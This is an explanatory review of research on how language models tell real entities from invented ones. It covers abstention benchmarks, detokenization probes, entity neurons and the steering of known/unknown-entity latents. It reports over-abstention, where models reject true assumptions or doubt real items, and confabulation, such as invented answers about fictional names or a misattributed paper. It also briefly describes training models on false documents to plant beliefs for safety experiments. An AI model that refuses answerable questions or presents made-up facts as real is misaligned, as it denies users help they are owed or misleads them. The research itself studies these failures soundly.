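Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on entities, but Gemini 3.6 Flash lost some of that gain. When asked what an invented term meant, each successive version answered as if the term were real more often, at 33%, 37% and 42% of questions. Chatbots that search the web before answering often do better, according to Jung and Gonen, probably because the search finds nothing.

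### Models that also doubt real things

A model could get a perfect score on PhantomBench by never answering, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common real items. Most models abstained much more on invented items than on real ones. But the three that abstained most on invented items (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their success may come from abstaining more in general.

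The same trade-off appears when researchers try to make models more sceptical. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared methods for catching false assumptions in questions. Many of these methods have a model list a question's assumptions and then check each one. On questions about cancer, almost every model rejected over 90% of the false assumptions, but all of them accepted fewer than half of the true ones.

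Only about 13 of 100 real user questions that the researchers examined contained a false presupposition. They therefore scored each method as 0.13 × (score on questions with false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (score on the rest). With these weights, a method that gains two points on questions with false presuppositions has a lower overall score if it loses more than 0.3 points on the rest. Simply answering the question scored highest overall.

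Pairing each invented item with a real one makes this kind of overcaution easy to detect. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) does this for programming. It uses 270 requests that a model cannot fulfil, many involving non-existent packages, and 91 nearly identical requests that it can fulfil.

### Can invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

Rare real concepts are hard to test at scale because somebody has to know the right answers, so Jung and Gonen propose using invented concepts instead. They compared how eight models responded to invented items, rare real items (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common real items (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and item type, abstention rates on invented items correlated at 0.78 with those on rare items and at 0.31 with those on common items.

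The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare items. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo. They measured how much the mix of kinds differed between two groups of items, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare items and 0.43 between invented and common ones. For OLMo 7B, which was trained on Dolma itself, the difference between invented and rare items was 0.05.

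This is good evidence that models treat invented and rare entities alike when deciding whether to answer. It doesn't show that their answers are equally inaccurate, because Jung and Gonen did not check whether the answers about rare entities were true. A model that describes an invented entity as real is always wrong, but a model that describes a rare real one may be recalling it correctly. PhantomBench can therefore indicate how often a model will try to answer a question about an obscure subject, but not how often that answer will be false.

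### Real or fictional?

In two papers from late 2026, researchers asked models more directly whether things exist. Both papers study the effects of training a model on documents that present false claims as true, a technique for giving models false beliefs in safety experiments. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) checked for side effects by asking the model "Is X real or fictional?", starting its answer with "It is", and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

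Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the test on Qwen3-8B. Their score for each entity was

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Each of 24 invented entities was paired with a real one of the same type, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine and the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy. Another 24 entities, all famous fictional ones, were paired the same way, such as Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle.

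| | Matched real entities | Invented entities | Matched real entities | Famous fictional entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| After training on documents about one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.988 | 0.063 |

The original model distinguished real entities from invented ones almost perfectly. It also labelled famous fictional entities correctly, so its answers can't depend on fame alone. But a model can recall that Sherlock Holmes is fictional because many texts say so. It has no such information about an invented name like orrenite, so it may answer "fictional" for any name it doesn't recognise.

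Training on false documents narrowed the gap, almost entirely by making invented entities seem more real. Nutter and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen3-14B after training it on documents about an invented AI company. The average score for invented entities unrelated to the documents rose from about 6% to 60%, and even Harry Potter's rose from 1% to 55%.

The original models' near-perfect scores partly reflect how Nutter and colleagues built the test. They tried fifteen wordings and kept the seven that best separated real from unreal entities. One rejected wording, "In truth, X is", did not separate them at all. The researchers also dropped five entities that one of their models misjudged. The real entities in both papers are well documented, so neither paper shows how a model would respond when asked about a real village that hardly anyone has written about.

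### The right label and the wrong answer

GPT-OSS 20B at its low reasoning setting is the clearest case of a model contradicting its own judgment about what exists. It treated 4.7% of PhantomBench's invented entities as real when asked whether they existed, but 80.4% when asked where they were or took place. For roughly three-quarters of the entities, it must have doubted their existence in one conversation and given a location in another.

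The form of the question probably explains part of this. "No" is a normal answer to "Is this a real event?", but in most text, a question about where an event took place is followed by the name of a place. A correct "no" also doesn't prove that the model has detected that something doesn't exist, since Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found that models asked to check assumptions reject many true ones as well.

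## How does a model recognise a string as a word or name it has stored?

A language model receives most uncommon words in pieces and has no list of words to search. Llama 2, for example, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to compass directions. To use what it learned about the word in training, the model has to combine the pieces into a representation of the whole, a process researchers call detokenization. An early clue, described in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), was that certain neurons (single units of a feed-forward layer) responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

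### From pieces to a whole word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, describe two steps by which a model recognises a word split into several tokens. Suppose the model reads "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first few layers, attention carries information from "un" and "h" to "appiness", the first position that can attend to the whole word. Feed-forward layers then use the combined information to add a representation of "unhappiness", which comes to dominate the hidden state there.

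Their evidence for the first step comes from 5,571 words that Llama2-7B reads as two subword tokens. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, and then this attention fell by up to 90%. Single-token words also attended to what came before them, but less than the second tokens did in the early layers and more in the later ones.

To test the second step, they split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and looked for the vocabulary item that the hidden state at "ing" most resembled. It was the full word in 85% of cases. In about 5% of layers, the feed-forward output also resembled the full word. Removing these outputs cut the figure to 18%, whereas removing the same number of random outputs made little difference. The researchers also split the names of countries in this way, and the model still gave the right capital for 88% of them. This fell to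 74% after they removed random outputs and to 41% after they removed the ones that resembled the country's name.

As a model forms a representation of a whole word, its hidden states lose information about the word's individual tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes to identify nearby subword tokens from the hidden states of two Llama models. At the last token of a word or name, the probes quickly became unable to identify the earlier tokens, or even the last token itself. This did not happen at other positions. The names studied were all known entities, so the study does not show what happens with plausible fictional towns or people who are not famous.

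Models can also assemble words from text that is split in unusual ways. According to *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), models that receive text one character at a time rebuild, in their hidden states, between 51% and 97% of the usual subword tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models often rebuild intermediate pieces before the full word.

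### Telling words from shuffled nonwords

A model that has stored certain words might have different hidden states for them than for strings that only look like words. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words, each two to four subword tokens long, from a collection of old books. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words while keeping each token in a position where it normally occurs, so the "ing" of "directing" still came at the end. Their probe classified each test item as a word or nonword using the labels of the four already labelled items with the most similar hidden states.

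In the first layers of Llama2-7B, the probe did little better than guessing. The two groups began to separate between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32.

A probe could score well even if the model had stored no words, because the shuffled pieces seldom occur side by side in normal text. The researchers therefore repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of words split into three or more. In "unhappiness", that piece is "h", and "un" and "h" occur together at least as often as the full word does. If familiar pairs were enough for a high score, the probe should have worked there too. Its accuracy was only 61%, so most of the signal appears only once the word is complete.

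This control does not show that the model has an entry for each word. The last position has access to one more piece than the position before it, so it has more evidence about whether the sequence is familiar. A model that had only learned which whole sequences occurred in its training text would produce the same pattern, so the probe may be detecting whether a sequence occurred in that text.

The probe's mistakes are consistent with either account. It tended to misclassify rare, complex words such as "Unitarianism" as nonwords, and to classify nonwords as words when they resembled real ones, as "quadruropic" and "nonwith" do. People also find nonwords more plausible when they contain recognisable parts.

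### Are shuffled nonwords too easy?

Shuffling does nothing to preserve the sound sequences that make a nonword plausible to people, so many of the results must look like gibberish. A plausible nonword like "blick" seems a fairer test.

Kaplan and colleagues tried this using the ARC Nonword Database, a collection of nonwords that psychologists built to resemble real words. The probe separated these from real words more accurately than it had separated the researchers' own shuffled nonwords. They take this as a sign that the shuffled nonwords were suitably difficult. But the ARC nonwords all have one syllable, while words that need several subword tokens are usually longer, so the probe may have been detecting length or some other difference between the two lists.

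Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, matched their items much more closely. They derived each nonword from a real word of the same length, with equally common syllable sequences, such as "monding" from "sending". They then checked which of the two a model found more probable after a single space. The best model that used subword tokens chose the real word for 87.8% of common words and 81.6% of rare ones. Models that read single characters scored 97% to 99% on common words, even when they were tiny. (Making nonwords automatically has its hazards. The paper's opening example of a nonword, "moggie", is a British word for a cat.)

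These scores measure the probability of the string, not the contents of hidden states, and the researchers' method of calculating them may put subword models at a disadvantage. They took the negative logarithm of each piece's probability and averaged it over the pieces. Suppose, with made-up figures, that "sending" is a single subword token with a value of 9, while "monding" has two pieces with values of 10 and 6. The nonword averages 8, a lower and therefore better score, although the whole string is far less probable. This could explain why one version of GPT-2 gave the real word the better score for only 36% of common words but 79% of rare ones, which are more likely to have several pieces.

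A model's accuracy at distinguishing words from nonwords depends on how the experimenter made the nonwords and where the strings were split into subword tokens, so a single figure is little guide to its general ability. The splits can also hide clues that people use. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Italian speakers, who had chosen which of two nonwords seemed closer in meaning to a real word. The models agreed with people 49% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler program that represents words by their overlapping letter sequences agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian suffix meaning "little", but it splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe".

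### Reading a word back out of a hidden state

Hidden states that differ between words and nonwords may still not identify particular words. To test whether they do, Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama2-7B the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with X replaced by the hidden state from the last piece of a word. To succeed, the model had to write out all the pieces of the word from that one vector.

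Given hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of the words correctly, even though it had never received such vectors as input during training. Counting success at any layer raised the figure to 77.4%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the other 22.6% may be missing from the model's internal lexicon, meaning the set of words it can retrieve from their pieces. This lexicon need not have one entry per word, since several layers may contribute to the same representation.

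If a model fails to repeat a word from its hidden state, that is only weak evidence that the model has not stored it. The hidden state might represent the word's meaning well but its spelling badly, or the prompt might be a poor way to extract the word. Success doesn't prove that the word is stored either, because the model could be copying traces of its separate pieces. One way to test for this is to feed back hidden states from sequences that are not words or names, as a later study of names did.

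A model can also retrieve a stored word that the string only resembles. When the researchers added a typo to a common word, the hidden state at the last piece most resembled the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. This helps a model read typos, but it might also lead the model to treat a new name as a misspelling of a familiar one.

### Tracing assembly by swapping activations

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely by splitting words that Llama2-7B normally receives whole into two pieces. They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the hidden state for the intact word, using cosine similarity near the end of the network. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91 against "poor", but "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against "error".

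A low score affects what the model predicts next. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

The splits of "poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so any difference at "or" must have come from the previous piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from a run on "poor" into a run on "error", one layer at a time, for 6,409 such pairs. The swap had by far its largest effect at Layer 1 (the second layer, because they count from zero), where it closed 53% of the gap between the failed split and a successfully assembled "poor". A similar swap between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had about an eighth of the effect.

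Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Swapping Layer 1's attention output between these words closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping its feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention evidently passes on information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the current piece. The next few layers finish assembling the word. Two-piece words were mostly assembled by Layer 2 and six-piece words by Layer 6. Attention and feed-forward layers played the same roles in all twelve models studied, though in some the process was spread over as many as ten layers.

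Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about what the feed-forward layer does. As they scaled its output from zero to normal strength, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that looking up a stored word would have produced a sudden jump. This doesn't follow, because they scaled the output after the layer had computed it. Adding half of a looked-up vector would also give an intermediate result.

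Busigin and Pinter also built a probe that predicts from an early layer whether the model will successfully assemble a word from its pieces. For Llama2-7B, its AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. The test compared only the best fifth of the splits with the worst fifth, which is easier than judging every case. Every word tested was also common enough to have its own subword token, so the probe detects whether the model has assembled a word it certainly knows, and a low score doesn't show that a word is invented. They note that their method cannot cover rare words, technical terms or most names, because these have no single-token version to compare against.

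### From words to names

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, studied names in news stories, most of which take two or more subword tokens. They trained a single vector that prompts a model to write out a name when given the hidden state from the name's last token. As a control, they trained another such vector on random three-token sequences from the same text. The table shows how often Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced the sequence exactly.

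| | Names | Random stretches of text |
|---|---|---|
| From the hidden state alone | 65% | 9% |
| With the original sentence also available | 93% | 19% |

The 9% in the first row makes it unlikely that the model merely unpacks the preceding pieces, since that should work for random text too. How often a name occurred in a large training collection mattered more than how many pieces it had. However, the control used random stretches of text rather than plausible invented names, so it doesn't show what would happen with a name like "Wilson Brown".

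Many of the errors were informative. The model turned Roberto Mancini into Carlo Mazzone, another figure from Italian football, and the biathlete Ole Einar Bjørndalen into Bjørn Dæhlie, another Norwegian skier. In these cases, the hidden state seems to have contained the person's nationality and field but not enough to identify the person. (One "error" was to give "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which is the same city.)

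In the second row, the model could copy the name from the sentence. Morand and colleagues rely mainly on these copying results to conclude that models can represent and manipulate any multi-token entity, even one absent from their training text. But for a rare name, the hidden state only needs to contain enough information to find the name again in the sentence. The model still has to identify where the name begins and ends. Its poor results on random stretches show that it doesn't have a general ability to copy three tokens, and that it handles even unfamiliar names as units.

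*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes two groups of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step). One group copies whole words and names by their meaning, and the other copies text verbatim, one subword token at a time. With the second group, a model can therefore repeat a name accurately without using any representation of what it refers to.

Hidden states also differ between entities that share a name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how tightly mentions of one entity cluster and how well they separate from mentions of others. In Llama-2 7B, mentions of the country of Georgia and the US state were mixed before the first layer and clearly separate by layer 8. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores across five models were 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with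 several names, such as the rugby team known as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

Much of this separation comes from context. The researchers gave the model each sentence twice and used the hidden state from the second copy, which could draw on the whole sentence. Sentences about the state of Georgia tend to resemble each other, regardless of what the model has stored about it. All the entities were real and had at least five mentions in the data, but five similar sentences about an invented town might well form a cluster too.

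### Assembling a name and recognising it

A model can therefore build a usable representation of a name it never encountered in training. If a story introduces a goalkeeper called Wilson Brown, the model can treat the two words as one name, repeat it later and connect it with details about him in the story. This requires no stored information about him. To recognise a name, the model would also have to use its representation to retrieve something it stored during training.

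In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for where this retrieval begins. For each of 200 famous entities, they searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six layers. The cell for Barack Obama stayed the same for most misspellings of his name, and the cell for Paris responded to the city's name in other languages. This suggests that the cells track the entity rather than a particular sequence of subword tokens.

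Reversing the activity of Obama's cell reduced the model's recall of facts about him by almost 90% and left its recall about Donald Trump nearly unchanged. The cells for 131 of the 200 entities passed this kind of test. The researchers also took questions the model could already answer, replaced the names with the letter X, and activated the matching cell at that position. A correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of the questions, compared with 2% when they activated a different entity's cell. They chose the best activation strength for each entity separately, which probably makes the 63% somewhat too high.

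The effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other six models, and all the entities were famous. Some entities also share a cell. In Yona and colleagues' list, the city of Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The god Thor also has a cell that passed the test, so these cells can give access to stored information about someone who never existed.

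## What inside a model marks an entity as known or unknown, and what does that mark do?

An entity cell, like the one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, responds to a single entity. To determine whether it can answer a question about any given name, a model would need a more general signal, such as one that is present whenever it can recall facts about the named thing, or whenever it can't. Ferrando and colleagues searched for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models and found two sparse autoencoder latents, one active mostly on known entities and the other mostly on unknown ones. Changing these latents can change whether the model answers. Later studies have reproduced both findings but cast doubt on whether the model normally relies on these latents.

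### Choosing two latents out of thousands

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its answers with Wikidata's records of attributes such as directors, birthplaces and albums. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none, and dropped those with exactly one. Dropping these entities probably keeps some lucky guesses out of the labels, but it also makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be if every entity were included.

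For every latent in every layer, they recorded whether it was active at the last subword token of each name. The separation score for unknown entities is

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

where f(unknown) is the share of unknown entities on which the latent is active, and f(known) is the same share for known entities. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that is active on every unknown entity and no known one scores 1, and a latent that is equally common in both groups scores 0. The score ignores how strongly the latent is active.

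A latent could score well overall by responding only to unfamiliar athletes, so the researchers calculated separate scores for athletes, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by the lowest of its four scores. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of subword tokens in ordinary text, because they respond to much more than names.

The made-up counts below show why the lowest score matters. Suppose there are 200 unknown and 200 known entities of each type.

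| | Latent A: active on unknown, known | Score | Latent B: active on unknown, known | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 180, 10 | 0.85 | 130, 20 | 0.55 |
| Films | 170, 14 | 0.78 | 120, 14 | 0.53 |
| Songs | 120, 20 | 0.50 | 124, 20 | 0.52 |
| Cities | 40, 20 | 0.10 | 110, 14 | 0.48 |

For players, latent A is active on 180/200 = 0.90 of the unknown entities and 10/200 = 0.05 of the known ones, so it scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A has a higher average score than latent B over the four types (0.56 against 0.52), but it is almost useless for cities. B ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.48 and A's is 0.10.

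The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores climbed until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best unknown-entity latent was active on "Wilson Brown", "Turquoise Submarine", and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The table shows how often each latent was active.

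| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| For known entities | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the separation is far from clean. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent. Some of the 22% in Gemma 2 9B may come from titles shared with older songs, and the researchers acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training text.

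They also considered whether the latents only track how predictable a subword token is, since famous names are often predictable ("James" is an easy guess after "LeBron"). On a large sample of web text, the correlation between each latent and the probability of the subword token was never above 0.07. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because the latents were active on only 0.2% to 2.6% of subword tokens, so the correlation mostly reflects tokens where they were inactive. A more sensitive test would compare predictable and unpredictable names for which the model's factual recall is equally good.

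### Raising and removing the latents

Ferrando and colleagues next tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes abstains from answering. They turned their sentences into questions and used 100 about unknown entities. They added a latent's direction to the hidden state at the last subword token of the name and at the markers that follow the question, then checked the responses for stock phrases of abstention.

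Raising the unknown-entity latent made the model abstain on almost all of the questions, and also on one about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity latent reduced abstention slightly, and the model then invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity direction reduced abstention sharply.

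These interventions were very strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself. In one example, the model's answers about the real player Leo Barnhorst changed with the steering strength. With no steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and from 800 it mostly wrote about a "Leo Barnhart" instead.

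The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already abstained on most questions about unknown entities, and raising its known-entity latent did not make it abstain less.

The experiment's success in a chat model is surprising because the autoencoders learned their latents from the base model, which had not yet been trained to abstain. The researchers take this as evidence that chat training reuses an existing signal. Developers may only need to train how a model responds to unknown names, since it can already distinguish them from known ones.

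The latents also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads in later layers move facts from the last subword token of a name to the end of the text, where the model predicts the answer. For example, one head extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and another extracts "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to a name, even a known one, and raising the known-entity latent increased it.

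The researchers compared each latent with ten random ones to check whether any sufficiently large push would have the same effect. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than all ten random latents did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of them did in Llama. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than nine random latents did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it outperformed only one random latent, while the second-ranked latent outperformed nine.

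The results were much weaker when the model was asked directly about its knowledge. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities when asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Raising either latent shifted the answer in the expected direction, but only a little for unknown entities. The signal therefore seems to affect whether the model answers a question more than what it reports about its own knowledge.

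### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from late 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, which resemble sparse autoencoder latents. For each prompt they studied, they drew an attribution graph, which traces how active features strengthen or weaken one another and the prediction of the next word. The graph describes the imitation network, so they tested the graph's predictions by changing features in the real model. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

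One of these examples uses the name Michael Batkin, which the model does not recognise. When the researchers used Claude as a base model, without the usual chat formatting, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a normal conversation, the same model apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

In the attribution graph for the apology, features for sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards an apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they appear to be on by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen them further. The "unknown name" features respond to the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names, which suggests that they too switch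 on whenever a name appears.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

On this account, the model abstains by default unless recognising a name suppresses that response, so it doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown. People seem to reject nonwords in a similar way, because they fail to find them in memory. Ferrando and colleagues put the emphasis differently, describing a latent that responds specifically to unknown names, but a feature that is on for every name until recognition suppresses it would produce the same activity.

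Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by intervening on it. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

One result did not fit, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain about Jordan. The features that recognise him may still have been suppressing abstention, but the circuit as drawn doesn't specify how strong each influence should be. The interventions that worked needed feature values far above those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given,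 so it can't show whether known names attract more attention in Claude, as they do in Gemma.

### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The circuit can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not help write.

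They then asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project. Claude replied that it could not confidently name a paper by Batson. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active, and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, Claude made up an answer about Batson too.

In the question about Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly. When the researchers inhibited them, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough inhibition Claude abstained. Recognising the name had probably suppressed abstention, even though recognising Karpathy is not the same as remembering a paper by him, and Claude then produced a plausible title.

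Part of the problem is that the mark concerns only the entity, while a question also concerns one of its attributes. A model that can give a player's team and birthplace may still be unable to give his height. The labels in the Gemma study have the same gap, since an entity counts as known if the model gets two of its attributes right, however many others it gets wrong.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that differed between questions a model answered correctly and those it got wrong. They used questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had attempted, and examined its hidden state just before the answer began. The best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The hidden state therefore contained some information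 about coming errors, but Gemma 2B attempted the answers anyway.

### What happens at natural strengths?

A latent that changes the model's behaviour only at values the latent never normally reaches may play little part in how the model normally behaves. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this applies to the two Gemma 2 2B latents.

They first reproduced the original findings. On 800 entities not used in the selection, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent with 0.745. Strong steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions. Scoring by the original study's list of stock phrases would have given 92%, presumably because some responses contain such a phrase but still answer the question. Part of the near-total abstention in the original study may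 therefore come from the scoring.

In the next test, they set the latent to a chosen value at the last subword token of the name and left the rest of the prompt alone. The latent's value was usually around 5 on these questions, and the highest they observed was 31.7.

| Unknown-entity latent | Value | Questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | About 5 | 37.0% |
| Set to a high natural value | 15.5 | 38.5% |
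| Set to the value that strong steering reaches | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The rise of 1.5 percentage points at the natural value is too small to distinguish from chance. Even the extreme value adds only 12 points, compared with 46 for the original procedure, which also changed the markers after the question. So most of the original effect probably came from the changes at those later positions, where there is no name to recognise.

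Che and Li also swapped latent values between 148 questions about unknown entities and 148 matched questions about known ones. The model abstained on 41 more of the unknown-entity questions. If the unknown-entity latent accounted for this difference, copying its value from each unknown-entity question into its match should add about 41 abstentions, and copying in the other direction should remove about 41. The swaps added five and removed three. Swapping the known-entity latent instead added two and removed eight. None of the four results was clearly different from zero.

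A third test used pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. The known-entity latent was also higher for common names, but copying its value into the question with the rare name lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state at the end of the name recovered almost all of the gain (10.6 points). That hidden state evidently matters for recall, but this latent accounts for almost none of its effect.

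The attention results may hold up better, because the statistical tests of attention in Gemma used a strength of 100, a quarter of the lowest strength in the abstention experiments. By Che and Li's measurements, this would raise the unknown-entity latent by about 28, bringing it close to the highest value it reaches naturally.

The two latents might also be poor summaries of a real signal. Che and Li therefore used the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the position along this direction from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it from the questions about unknown entities eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying reproduced only 27% of the difference, while removal eliminated 61%.

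The result for Llama is the best evidence so far that an "unknown" signal at its natural strength is enough to make a model abstain. Removing the signal had only a small effect, which suggests that the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour. Che and Li note that later parts of a model can compensate for a change in an earlier one. The effect may also have been small because they edited only one position in one layer. Removing a different direction, for refusing on instruction, reduced refusals by about 5 points when done at one position and by 45 when done everywhere. The breadth of the edit may also explain why altering all of Gemma's weights had such a large effect in the original study.

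Steering can still be useful without revealing how a model works. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, reports directions linked to made-up facts about unknown entities, and steering along these directions can change a model's behaviour with little disruption. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, proposes training the benefit of steering into the model, so that no one has to intervene each time it writes.

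### Is abstention the default in other models?

The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, but some smaller models seem to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, 296 of which concerned events from before the model's training text ended, including obscure ones such as the winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The model got 156 of the 296 wrong and did not abstain on any of them. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about more recent events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. Kazei concludes that the model was responding to the date rather than to its own uncertainty.

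Qwen's hidden states still differed between the questions it abstained on and those it got wrong. Pushing them along a single direction could make every response begin like an abstention, but only about a third of the responses continued as one. Writing the opening words for Qwen, without changing its hidden states, led to abstention equally often. Pushing the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. In Qwen, this direction seems to control how a response opens rather than what the model can recall.

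Kazei also looked for a feature specific to wrong answers and found none. When Qwen answered wrongly, it appeared to use its ordinary answering process, but with the fact missing. Claude behaves similarly without chat formatting, when it names a sport for Batkin.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports equally large differences between models. When asked about invented entities, for example "What is the capital of Norlandia?", Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70% of the questions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B to about 60%, and Llama 3.2 1B to none.

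Training probably accounts for much of this. Kazei points out that Meta's report on Llama 3 describes how developers tested what the model knew, found questions it answered confidently but wrongly, and generated abstentions for them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent stage. Ferrando and colleagues observe that the Gemma 2 report mentions including some examples that encourage abstention. However, the developers apparently didn't choose those examples by testing the model in this way.

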